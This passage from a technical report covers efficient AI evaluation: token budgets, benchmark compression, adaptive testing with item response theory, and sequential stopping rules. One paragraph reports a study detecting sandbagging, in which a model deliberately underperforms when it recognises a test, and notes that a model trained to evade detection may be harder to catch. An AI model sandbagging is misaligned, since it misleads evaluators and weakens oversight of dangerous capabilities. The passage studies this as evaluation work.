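The actual saving may be much smaller. If the agent stops as soon as it solves a task, the 60 easy tasks need at most 2.5 million tokens each under either limit. A single round at 50 million would then use at most 2.15 billion tokens, slightly less than the staged plan, because the staged plan repeats 40 runs from the beginning. The staged plan saves the most when an agent fails to detect that it has succeeded and keeps revising its work. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used all 10 million tokens.

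When agents do stop on success, the first stage is still useful because the tester can examine the failures before starting long runs, and some may be due to a broken test environment. The tester can also pause unfinished runs and resume only a random sample. If 20 of the 40 unfinished runs continue to 50 million tokens and six succeed, the estimate is 12 successes among the 40 and a score of 72%, with a standard error of about 3 points. The whole evaluation then takes at most 1.2 billion tokens.

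Restarting failed tasks from the beginning can also inflate the score, because the agent gets a second attempt only at the tasks it failed. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task regardless of the limit, it scores 50% on average in the first stage, and rerunning the failures raises that to 75%. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of work by Lyptus Research, describes how researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens. The model's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Some of that increase could be due to the second attempt. A tester can check by counting the reruns that succeeded within the original limit, since those didn't need the extra tokens.

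### Telling when a curve has levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is measured in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a slope below 1 counts as level. A curve can therefore rise by about 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens and still count as level. With 500 runs, one success in that last half of the budget leaves the curve level, but two make it count as rising. With 60 runs (12 FrontierMath problems at five runs each), a single late success produces a slope of 5.5, so the test is reliable only with many runs.

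By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the narrow cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Mythos Preview, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

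The test procedure can also flatten a curve. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave the same answer three times in a row in different words. This rule ended at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. A scaffold that pushed the model to try something new might have kept those curves rising.

A high share of failed runs reaching the limit doesn't always mean the limit is too low. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, reports that one model reached the limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Giving it substantially more tokens barely improved its success rate, so it was probably stuck. A low share is more informative, because an agent whose failed runs usually end before the limit would gain little from a larger budget.

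Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on its March study, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It should fall as the limit rises and more runs succeed, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that would fail anyway. AISI suggests the lowest point as a way to choose the limit without overspending, but the agent may need a much higher limit to show its full ability. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The cost per success is at most 40 million tokens at the lower limit, but at the higher limit it is at least 117 million if failed runs use all their tokens. The lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attacker would spend, but a tester who stops at that limit would miss most of what the model can do.

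A limit that was high enough for one model may be too low for the next. In August 2026, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off for models from every release period, but the largest useful number of tokens grew over time. A success rate that stays at zero for one model can also rise suddenly with newer ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the institute's hardest simulated network, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run.

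### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

If short runs could predict the results of long ones, most of the long runs would be unnecessary. The simplest forecast assumes that each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of points, as in AISI's cyber results. Suppose 400 runs give a score of 40% at 1.25 million tokens and 45% at 2.5 million. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million is 4.3 doublings, so the forecast at 50 million is 45 + (4.3 × 5), or about 67%.

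The five-point rise comes from only 20 runs and has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Over 4.3 doublings, the standard error grows to 4.7 points, giving a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. That margin assumes the line stays straight, which it did not on HealthBench.

*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a more detailed formula that predicts the performance of a system of AI research agents from the number of agents and the hours they work. The formula closely matches the results for one to eight agents over 72 hours. However, the fit used results from the full 72 hours, so it doesn't show that a short trial would have predicted the later results.

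Jorgensen and colleagues offer a reason why the overall curve is smooth and why it is difficult to extend. For any one task, the chance of success rises from low to high within a fairly narrow range of tokens. The overall curve looks smooth because this range differs between tasks. A run with a low token limit therefore provides a lot of information about tasks whose range it reaches and little about the harder ones.

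Their results are encouraging for comparisons between models. A statistical model fitted to 20 runs, all cut off at 1 million tokens, could distinguish one generation of models from the next. The full evaluation ran 107 tasks five times each with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, for a total of up to 26.75 billion. But it remained hard to predict which tasks a new model would solve for the first time, and those tasks matter most to someone looking for a dangerous ability. For now, a claim that a new model still can't do something needs long runs, even though short ones can show that it is better than the last model.

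## Choosing fewer test items

When each test run is long, fewer runs fit in a limited budget, so it helps to know which tasks an evaluation can do without. Many benchmark items are redundant because a system that passes one item tends to pass others like it. Benchmark compression uses this overlap to test systems with fewer items.

Running 30 models through the 42 scenarios of HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000, according to Hugging Face. In an early demonstration of how to reduce testing, Perlitz and colleagues found that a hundredth to a two-hundredth of the computing would have ranked the models in nearly the same order. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, gives every model a short test and then tests only the leading candidates more thoroughly. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) describes how to cut MMLU, a set of about 14,000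 multiple-choice exam questions, to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. Choosing the 100 questions at random would give an average error of about 4 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right.

### Why items overlap

A formula from educational testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows how much the overlap matters when a tester compares systems:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

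Here k is the number of items and ρ is the average correlation, across systems, between results on any two items. The reliability is the expected correlation between scores from two different sets of k similar items. If the reliability is close to 1, it hardly matters which set the tester uses.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) measured a ρ of 0.30 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, and 0.03 for Online Mind2Web, which has 300 web tasks. By the formula, 20 tasks like those in Terminal-Bench give a reliability of 0.90, about the same as all 300 tasks in Online Mind2Web.

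*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on benchmark compression. It cites evidence that less than 20% of the items in some widely used benchmarks can give results close to those of the full set, but finds no percentage that is safe in every case. The number of items needed depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect, the acceptable error rate and the range of topics to cover. It also depends on the models being compared, since an item that separates weak models from average ones is useless for comparing two strong ones.

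### Fixed subsets

The simplest subset is a random one. It needs no preparation, and its average is an unbiased estimate of the full score. In a *stratified* sample, which is similar to the random checks within risk tiers, the tester draws some items from every group, such as every subject, and weights each group's result by its share of the full benchmark.

Choosing *anchor items* requires results from earlier models. For each item, the tester lists which models passed and which failed, and a clustering program groups items with similar lists. The new model attempts only the anchor, the item at the centre of each group, and its result stands for the whole group. If an anchor represents 60 of 1,000 items, it counts for 6% of the score, so one chance mistake on it lowers the estimate by 6 points.

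Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, avoid these fixed weights. Their method first picks the item whose results are most informative about the earlier models' full scores. It then adds items that are also informative but overlap little with those already chosen. A regression fitted to the earlier models then predicts a full score from results on these items and on pairs of them.

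With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the items, this method had smaller errors and better rankings than competing methods on 13 pass-or-fail benchmarks. Applying the same regression to anchor items also improved predictions based on those items. But with very few earlier models, the method couldn't identify the informative items, and a broader selection gave smaller errors.

### Choosing items one at a time

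A fixed subset gives every model the same items, even if they are far too easy for one model and far too hard for another. Adaptive testing uses the answers so far to pick items of suitable difficulty. It usually relies on *item response theory*, which describes the chance that a model passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The model's ability is θ and the item's difficulty is b. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. Testers estimate a and b from the results of many earlier models, a step called calibration. They usually scale ability so that the average calibration model is at 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

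The information that an item provides about ability is

information = a²P(1 − P)

An item provides the most information about a system's ability when P, the probability that the system answers correctly, is 0.5, because the tester can't predict the result. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.3 requires 1 / 0.3², or 11.1 units of information. An item with discrimination a = 1.5 provides 0.56 units when P is 0.5 and only 0.11 when P is 0.95.

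| Chance of passing each item | Items needed, a = 1.5 | Items needed, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 5 |
| 80% | 31 | 8 |
| 95% | 104 | 26 |

A strong model therefore needs about five times as many items if they are all easy for it. To avoid this waste, an adaptive test repeats four steps:

1. estimate the model's ability from its answers so far;
2. choose an unused item that is highly informative at that ability;
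3. run the item;
4. update the estimate and its standard error.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*) built ATLAS, an adaptive testing system for five benchmarks. They used public results from more than 3,000 models, with 90% for calibration and 10% for testing. Their formula has an extra parameter for correct guesses. After the first item, ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative ones, to avoid relying too much on one type of question. It gives at least 30 items, then stops once the standard error is low enough or it has given 500.

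ATLAS needed 30 to 89 items per benchmark on average, while HellaSwag alone has 5,600 items. A comparison with 100 random items shows how much of that saving comes from adaptive selection. These are the results at the strictest of the three precision settings:

| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Error in ability: ATLAS / 100 random items | Error in percentage correct: ATLAS / 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
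| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 / 0.167 | 4.8 / 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 / 0.103 | 2.3 / 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 / 0.240 | 2.0 / 2.4 points |

To estimate the percentage of correct answers, ATLAS used 41 to 70 items in place of 100 random ones. This saving is useful, but random sampling alone achieves most of the reduction from thousands of items.

ATLAS has a larger advantage in measuring ability, which differs from the percentage correct. Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the hard items and the other on the easy ones. On HellaSwag, 31% of models moved more than ten places when Li and colleagues ranked them by ability. *Position* (2025) warns that testers can misread such results if they don't say which quantity they are measuring. A hospital that wants to know how many patients will get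 a correct answer needs the percentage, and it should include easy questions because patients ask them too.

Rankings by ability seem to be steadier than rankings by percentage correct. When Li and colleagues split WinoGrande into random halves, the correlation between the two halves' rankings was 0.981 using ability and 0.943 using percentage correct.

Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to models that are still in training, when developers may want to test many successive versions. According to Li and colleagues, it uses 102 models for calibration and gives every model the same number of items. It also gives models low-quality items much less often. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe its savings as similar to those of methods that shrink benchmarks to 1–3% of their items.

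Adaptive testing takes longer than running a fixed set, because each result has to arrive before the program can choose the next item. If 40 agent tasks take three hours each, a tester with enough machines can run them all at once in three hours, but running them adaptively takes 120. Choosing items in small batches reduces the wait, but the test adapts less often. Adaptive testing also gives models different items, so checking a comparison requires a full record of which items each model received.

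### Choosing which answers to grade

When experts grade the answers, their time may cost more than the model's. *Active testing* chooses which items to have them label. Liu and colleagues, who used a smaller model's answers to group the items and allocate the labels, saved different amounts on different benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Labels with random selection | Labels with active testing | Saving |
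|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

In a further test on MMLU-Redux, grouping the items and sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the squared error to 91% of that from random selection. Allocating labels by each group's estimated spread reduced it to 84%. Knowing the spreads exactly would have reduced it to 83%, so a better allocation rule could help little without better groups.

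Liu and colleagues also found that two versions of an earlier approach did no better than random selection. Both gave each item its own chance of selection, based on how uncertain the smaller model was about it, then weighted the results to correct for the unequal chances, as in the tax audits. If the smaller model is wrongly confident about an item, that item may have only a tenth of the usual chance of selection but count ten times as much when selected, so a few such items can dominate the estimate. Sampling at random within broad groups keeps the estimate unbiased without giving single items such large weights.

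The smaller model answers each of the 3,000 questions in MMLU-Redux ten times, giving 30,000 answers. At an assumed $0.001 per answer, this costs $30 and saves 56 labels, which is worthwhile if a label costs more than about 54 cents. An expert's label costs far more than that. But if each answer were an agent run costing 10 cents, the preparation would cost $3,000. Liu and colleagues tested only questions whose answers a program can check against a key, so the savings may not carry over to essays or open-ended advice.

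### When new models differ from old ones

Every method that uses past results assumes that the same items will be hard for new models. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets on models much stronger or weaker than the ones that supplied the data. A very strong model may pass every item in the subset, and the regression pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, so it underestimates the best models, which are often the ones a government institute most wants to measure.

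For stronger models, Bowyer and colleagues got the best results from a correction based on a random sample:

estimate = average predicted score on all items + average (actual − predicted) on the sampled items

If the predictions average 60% over the whole benchmark and 62% on a random sample, and the model passes 75% of that sample, the corrected estimate is 60 + (75 − 62) = 73%. The random sample keeps the estimate tied to the new model's own results. On models similar to the earlier ones, the correction was less accurate than the paper's main method.

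To test how well calibration lasts, Li and colleagues calibrated the ARC science questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later ones. At the strictest setting, the average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in percentage correct rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. The loss is moderate, but all these models came from one public leaderboard, and the result is weak evidence about a model far ahead of those in the calibration data.

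The item response model can also be wrong. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers and relatively few questions, while AI benchmarks have thousands of questions and sometimes only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that traditional estimation methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and that faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

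Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how this can spoil the choice of items. They divided their models into two halves and fitted a separate item response model to each. On AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half retained only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Many of those items had looked informative by luck, and a program that searches for the most informative items will pick these items. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised the share retained to 68%.

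Li and colleagues also checked how well the statistical models behind existing short tests fit the data. TinyBenchmarks, which estimated up to 15 separate abilities from only 395 AI models, fitted poorly on all five benchmarks. MetaBench, another set of short tests, fitted acceptably or well on three benchmarks but poorly on TruthfulQA. ATLAS fitted acceptably or well on all five, after its designers had removed items that more than 95% of AI models passed and items that barely distinguished between AI models.

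With enough items, random selection can match adaptive selection even when calibration works. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the two on eight safety benchmarks with results from up to 192 models. With about ten items, adaptive selection had 18–34% lower errors on three of the benchmarks. With 25 items, that advantage fell to 4–21%. With 50, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight. Adaptive selection kept its advantage longer for a combined score across all eight, where random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

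Calibration also costs money unless someone has already published the results. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $163 for running one agent on the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini. Running 30 agents to learn which tasks to keep would cost about $4,900. A version with half the tasks would save about $82 per agent, so the tester would have to evaluate 60 more agents to recover the cost. By then the calibration might well be out of date. A tester with no past results and only a few systems to compare should usually take a stratified random sample. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) proposes predicting an item's difficulty from its text, which could cut calibration costs.

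### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

Ndzomga looked for shorter versions of eight agent benchmarks, using results from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts solved. This removes 44–70% of the tasks, making the benchmark 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. Hugging Face gives a similar range of 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks, compared with 100 to 200 times for static benchmarks such as HELM.

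Part of the difference comes from the benchmarks' starting sizes. MMLU still has 100 questions after a 140-fold reduction, but the same reduction would leave less than one task in a benchmark of 50. Agents' results are also less correlated across tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.17 or lower in six of the eight benchmarks, perhaps partly because most of the data came from single runs, which luck affects more.

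The shorter versions preserved rankings much better than scores. In the hardest test, which used scaffolds that had not been used to select the tasks, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But the methods predicted at most 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90%. That loss matters less to a buyer choosing between two agents than to a department that requires a 95% pass rate.

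The rule fails when few tasks are of medium difficulty. Only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, were in the 30–70% range. Hugging Face found no general way to compress benchmarks whose evaluation requires training a new model, such as The Well.

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 strategies for selecting agent tasks without past results, using ten benchmarks. One strategy, *category partition*, sorts tasks by features such as software project, length and whether the text contains an error message, then takes one task from each category in turn. With 20% of the tasks, it had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the number of tasks from 500 to 100 and the cost from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 points.

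A single small error is weak evidence that this fivefold saving is better than Ndzomga's. The agent fails about 27% of the tasks, so a random sample of 100 from the 500 has a standard error of about 4 points, and about one such sample in six would also come within 0.8 points of the full score. The median errors across many agents are better evidence for the method.

The best strategy for finding failures was to have another model judge how difficult each task looked and run the hardest-looking ones first. Of the tasks this selected from SWE-bench Verified, 53% revealed a failure, compared with 27% of randomly selected tasks. The same tasks would give a poor estimate of the overall score, because the agent passes only 47% of them but about 73% of the full benchmark. A tester who needs both a score and a list of faults should select tasks separately for each purpose.

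For the Veterans Affairs appointment agent, compression would save little on the first evaluation. Running 50 of the 100 tasks would halve the bill for computing and reviewing runs, but that would save only $1,860 out of $59,320 because the department would already have paid to write all 100 tasks. For a second agent, which costs $5,320 to test, the same saving would be 35% of the cost. With no earlier results to go on, the department would have to choose tasks at random or by their text.

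### What a short test can miss about safety

A short test that ranks models correctly may not show whether any of them is safe enough. Suppose a hospital accepts assistants that give harmful answers to no more than 5% of questions. Three assistants with rates of 2%, 4% and 6% would be ranked the same way as three with rates of 12%, 14% and 16%, but two of the first three are acceptable and none of the others are.

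Compression also tends to remove the items where a new danger would first appear. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which all their models behaved the same way, because these can't distinguish between the models. If every earlier model refused a request for help with a poison, that item would be dropped, and the shortened test would miss a new model that complied. Ndzomga's rule removes tasks that fewer than 30% of earlier attempts solved, but an evaluation for dangerous abilities is meant to find out whether a new model can solve them.

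Some tasks that no agent solves are broken, and removing those improves the test. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 tasks that no agent had solved honestly and concludes that the pass rate alone can't show whether the agent or the task is at fault. Someone has to inspect such tasks before discarding them.

A random sample of test items can omit rare topics by chance. If ten of a benchmark's 1,000 items concern biological weapons, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of including none of them. The estimate of the overall score would still be sound. Stratified sampling prevents such omissions if the tester knows in advance which topics matter.

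A single safety score can also hide a trade-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their eight benchmarks measure three separate tendencies: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A model can raise its average across such benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind. They therefore built a separate 25-item test for each tendency. When they instead spread the same number of items over all the benchmarks, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings on TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

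Item response theory can help detect *sandbagging*, in which a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be especially cautious, either throughout a test or only on certain items. Checking the pattern caught at least 80% of the selective cases but only 35% of the uniform ones, and the cut-off used would also flag 10% of honest models. Adding a 40-item comparison with the model's earlier ability raised detection to 94–97% in every group. These models were following an instruction, and one trained to evade detection might be much harder to catch.

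Even a short test that reproduces the full benchmark perfectly has the benchmark's weaknesses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stress that it doesn't show how safely a model will behave in use. They recommend short tests for frequent checks during development, for example after a change to the model's instructions. Ndzomga would reserve full runs for setting up a benchmark, checking whether the short version still works and testing models after a major advance. For safety tests, it makes sense to keep a small set of critical items in every version, including those that all earlier models passed.

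## Deciding how often to repeat a test and when to stop

After choosing the tasks, the tester has to decide how many times to run each one. The tester can save money by stopping early if the answer is already clear, but only under a rule fixed in advance.

### New tasks or more repeats

If an agent attempts m tasks k times each, the variance of its average score is

variance = B / m + W / (m × k)

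B is the *between-task variance*, which is large when the agent passes some tasks much more often than others. W is the *within-task variance*, which is large when the agent often passes a task on one run and fails it on the next. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding repeats reduces only the second.

Suppose B is 0.15 and W is 0.10, which fits an agent that passes half its runs:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
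|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.9 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 2.0 points |

Even unlimited repeats would reduce the variance by a factor of only 1.67. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit for code evaluations and found factors from 1.05 to 1.71, depending on the model. Repeats help little when a model behaves consistently. In three runs of 100 data-processing tasks, *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same result every time on 93 tasks, compared with 78 or 79 for two other models.

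When new tasks are expensive to write, the best number of runs per task follows the same rule as the number of runs per system in a random sample of systems:

k = √( (W / B) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run) )

For the Veterans Affairs appointment agent, writing a task and having a person attempt it costs $500, and each run costs $6.20, including review. With the variances above, the formula gives about seven runs per task, close to METR's six. If the tester already has plenty of unused tasks, adding one costs nothing beyond the run itself, so it is best to run each task once.

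*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* recommends a trial with two or three runs per task to estimate both variances. It also warns against treating all runs as independent when calculating the margin of error. In the example of 100 tasks run six times each, that mistake would give a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 4.1.

Running more tasks from the same benchmark can't show how an agent would do on a different benchmark. In the data behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* attributes 33% of the variation in results to differences between tasks within a benchmark, 26% to differences between benchmarks and 24% to variation unexplained by its statistical model.

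### When repeats are needed

An agent's average pass rate can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. The pass rate changed little between runs, but of the 47 tasks the agent solved at least once, it solved only 14 all three times. Even among the 32 easy tasks, it solved 18 at least once and only seven all three times. A buyer who needs the agent to do the same job correctly every day can't tell from one run of each task whether it will.

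Some evaluations consist of a single long task. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulation in which agents run businesses in a shared marketplace, 35% of the variation in final scores was between runs of the same model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates the reliability of an average over n runs with the Spearman–Brown formula, treating runs as test items. For *Business Arena*, the reliability is 0.63 for one run, 0.83 for three and 0.94 for ten.

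Repeats can also show how far to trust a score. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to run 880 programming problems from LiveCodeBench five times each, when the budget covers only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. If a model always gets the same result on a given problem, running each problem once gives the same score as the full plan. But the tester has to repeat some problems to find out whether the results are that consistent.

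One method runs each of 880 problems once and a random 220 of them a second time. It uses how often the two runs disagree to limit how far the unobserved runs could move the score. The alternative, drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 planned runs at random, would leave about 210 problems untested. At the same 95% confidence level, the new method gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. Repeating only 88 problems reduced the width by 19% compared with random runs at the same budget, and repeating all 880 reduced it by 32%, hardly more than repeating 220.

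This method needs many tasks and consistent results. On agent tasks, it gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions. The number of tasks mattered even in artificial data where repeated runs always agreed. When the tester repeated about 10% of the tasks, the interval was 34% narrower than with random runs for 512 tasks but 31% wider for 128. Many agent benchmarks have fewer tasks than that. The interval also describes only the planned runs on these particular tasks, so a tester generalising to similar tasks must still allow for the between-task variance.

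### Why a tester can't stop as soon as the results look good

Suppose a department will accept an agent only if it fails at most 5% of its runs, and the agent's true failure rate is 10%. If the department looks at the results only after 100 runs, the agent has a 6% chance of passing. If the department looks after every 20 runs and stops at the first acceptable result, the chance rises to 45%. Most of the increase comes from the first look, when the agent has a 39% chance of having failed no more than one of its 20 runs.

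If a tester looks at the results to decide when to stop, good luck can end the test early, while bad luck leads to more runs and another chance to pass. The usual significance tests and margins of error assume that the tester chose the number of runs without looking at the results. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes stopping in response to the results as a form of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired answer.

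The same problem arises when a developer tests a new version, is disappointed by the result and adds another 50 runs to be sure. The extra runs are useful evidence, but the standard error for the combined total no longer has its usual meaning.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a look after every observation. It needs two failure rates, one that would be acceptable and one that would not, and the error probabilities the tester will tolerate. Take failure rates of 2% and 10%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. The test then works as follows:

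1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each pass, multiply it by 0.90 / 0.98, or 0.918, because a pass is slightly less likely at the higher failure rate.
3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.10 / 0.02, or 5.
4. If the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, reject the agent.
5. If it falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053, accept the agent.
6. Otherwise, do another run.

Two failures in the first two runs take the ratio to 25, so the tester rejects the agent. With no failures, the ratio falls below 0.053 after 35 passes and the tester accepts it. Each failure cancels the effect of about 19 passes. The tester can work out all the limits before starting:

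| Failures so far | Reject if passes are at most | Accept once passes reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 35 |
| 1 | – | 54 |
| 2 | 3 | 73 |
| 3 | 22 | 92 |
| 4 | 41 | 111 |

The smallest test of fixed size with the same limits on error takes 89 runs and accepts the agent if it fails no more than four of them. Wald's test usually needs fewer:

| | Fixed test | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| Average runs, true failure rate 2% | 89 | about 54 |
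| Average runs, true failure rate 5% | 89 | about 78 |
| Average runs, true failure rate 10% | 89 | about 38 |
| Chance of rejecting an agent that fails 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of accepting an agent that fails 10% | 5% | 5% |

*ConSol* (2025) uses the test to decide how many answers to draw from a model. It notes that when one of the two chosen rates is the true one, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same test to check whether an update has made an agent worse. In its example, detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% takes about 109 runs when the number is fixed in advance. By Wald's formulas, the sequential version needs about half as many on average.

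Running the appointment agent's test 35 fewer times would save $217. That is little compared with the cost of building the test, but the savings add up if the department repeats the check after every update.

Wald's test has no maximum length, and an agent with a failure rate between the two chosen rates can take far more than 89 runs. The tester should therefore cap the number of runs and decide beforehand what happens if the agent reaches the cap. The test also assumes that the runs are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Drawing tasks at random is a reasonable way to meet these assumptions. If the tester instead works through a list from easy to hard, the agent could be accepted before it reaches the hard tasks.

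Acceptance doesn't prove that the failure rate is 2%. After 35 passes and no failures, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is 8.2%, which rules out a rate of 10%. But a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs would almost certainly go unnoticed.

### Checking after every run

Often the tester wants to estimate a score rather than choose between two rates. An *anytime-valid* method lets the tester check an interval for the score after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true score at one sample size chosen in advance, whereas a 95% *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain it. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs confidence sequences for benchmark scores.

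One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine betting against each possible score. To test whether the failure rate could be 10%, the tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the agent will do better. At the odds implied by Wald's two rates, a pass multiplies the money by 0.98 / 0.90, or 1.089, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2. If the failure rate is 10%, the bet is fair, since 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.

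A bettor who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the betting continues. A tester can therefore bet on test results at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were 10%, and rule out that rate if the money reaches $20. With no failures, this takes 36 passes, one more than Wald's test needs. Repeating the process for every possible rate leaves an interval of rates that the tester hasn't ruled out.

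An interval that lets the tester stop at any time is wider than an ordinary one for the same number of runs. A tester who is certain to do exactly 500 runs and check the results once should use the ordinary interval.

Related methods extend the idea. *CELEUS* (2026) combines it with cheap estimates of each result and stops when the interval reaches a target width. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose the next test, and even which group of users to examine, based on what they have found, which suits testers who deliberately look for weaknesses. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies the approach to leaderboard rankings.

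Hsu and Shekhar also tried to shorten the test by using earlier models' results to pick the questions. In simulations with 500 questions, no selection method was always best, and random choice was often competitive. With the betting method, a rule designed to shrink the interval as fast as possible did much worse than random choice, even when it was given the model's true chance of answering each question correctly. Such a rule makes some questions very unlikely to be selected, and any of these could have a huge effect on the estimate if selected, so the bets have to be very cautious. Predictions from earlier models were less useful when the new model differed from those models. A tester without good data on similar models can therefore choose questions at random and use the simpler betting interval.

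### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The UK AI Security Institute's software for this purpose, *optstop*, uses a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible pass rates and narrows it as results arrive. By default, the software stops testing once the range that contains the pass rate with 97% probability is less than 5 percentage points wide. It applies the same kind of rule to individual items, so it can stop repeating those whose results are already clear and continue with the others.

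Pilditch tested the software in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items run ten times each, or about 2,000 runs. The software let every run finish but recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%, and the scores there differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

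| Type of score | Average share of runs removed |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 73% |
| Ordered categories, such as 0 to 10 | 75% |
| Continuous | 95% |

A continuous score saves the most because each result contains more information than a pass or fail. Savings were also larger when performance was very high or very low.

These percentages depend on the original plan. Ten runs of every item is a generous plan for estimating an average, and Pilditch notes that a plan with fewer runs would leave less to cut. A fixed test that ended at the same points would also have been accurate, coming within 1.7 points of the full result on average for pass-or-fail scores. The software's main benefit is that the tester doesn't have to guess the right number of runs beforehand.

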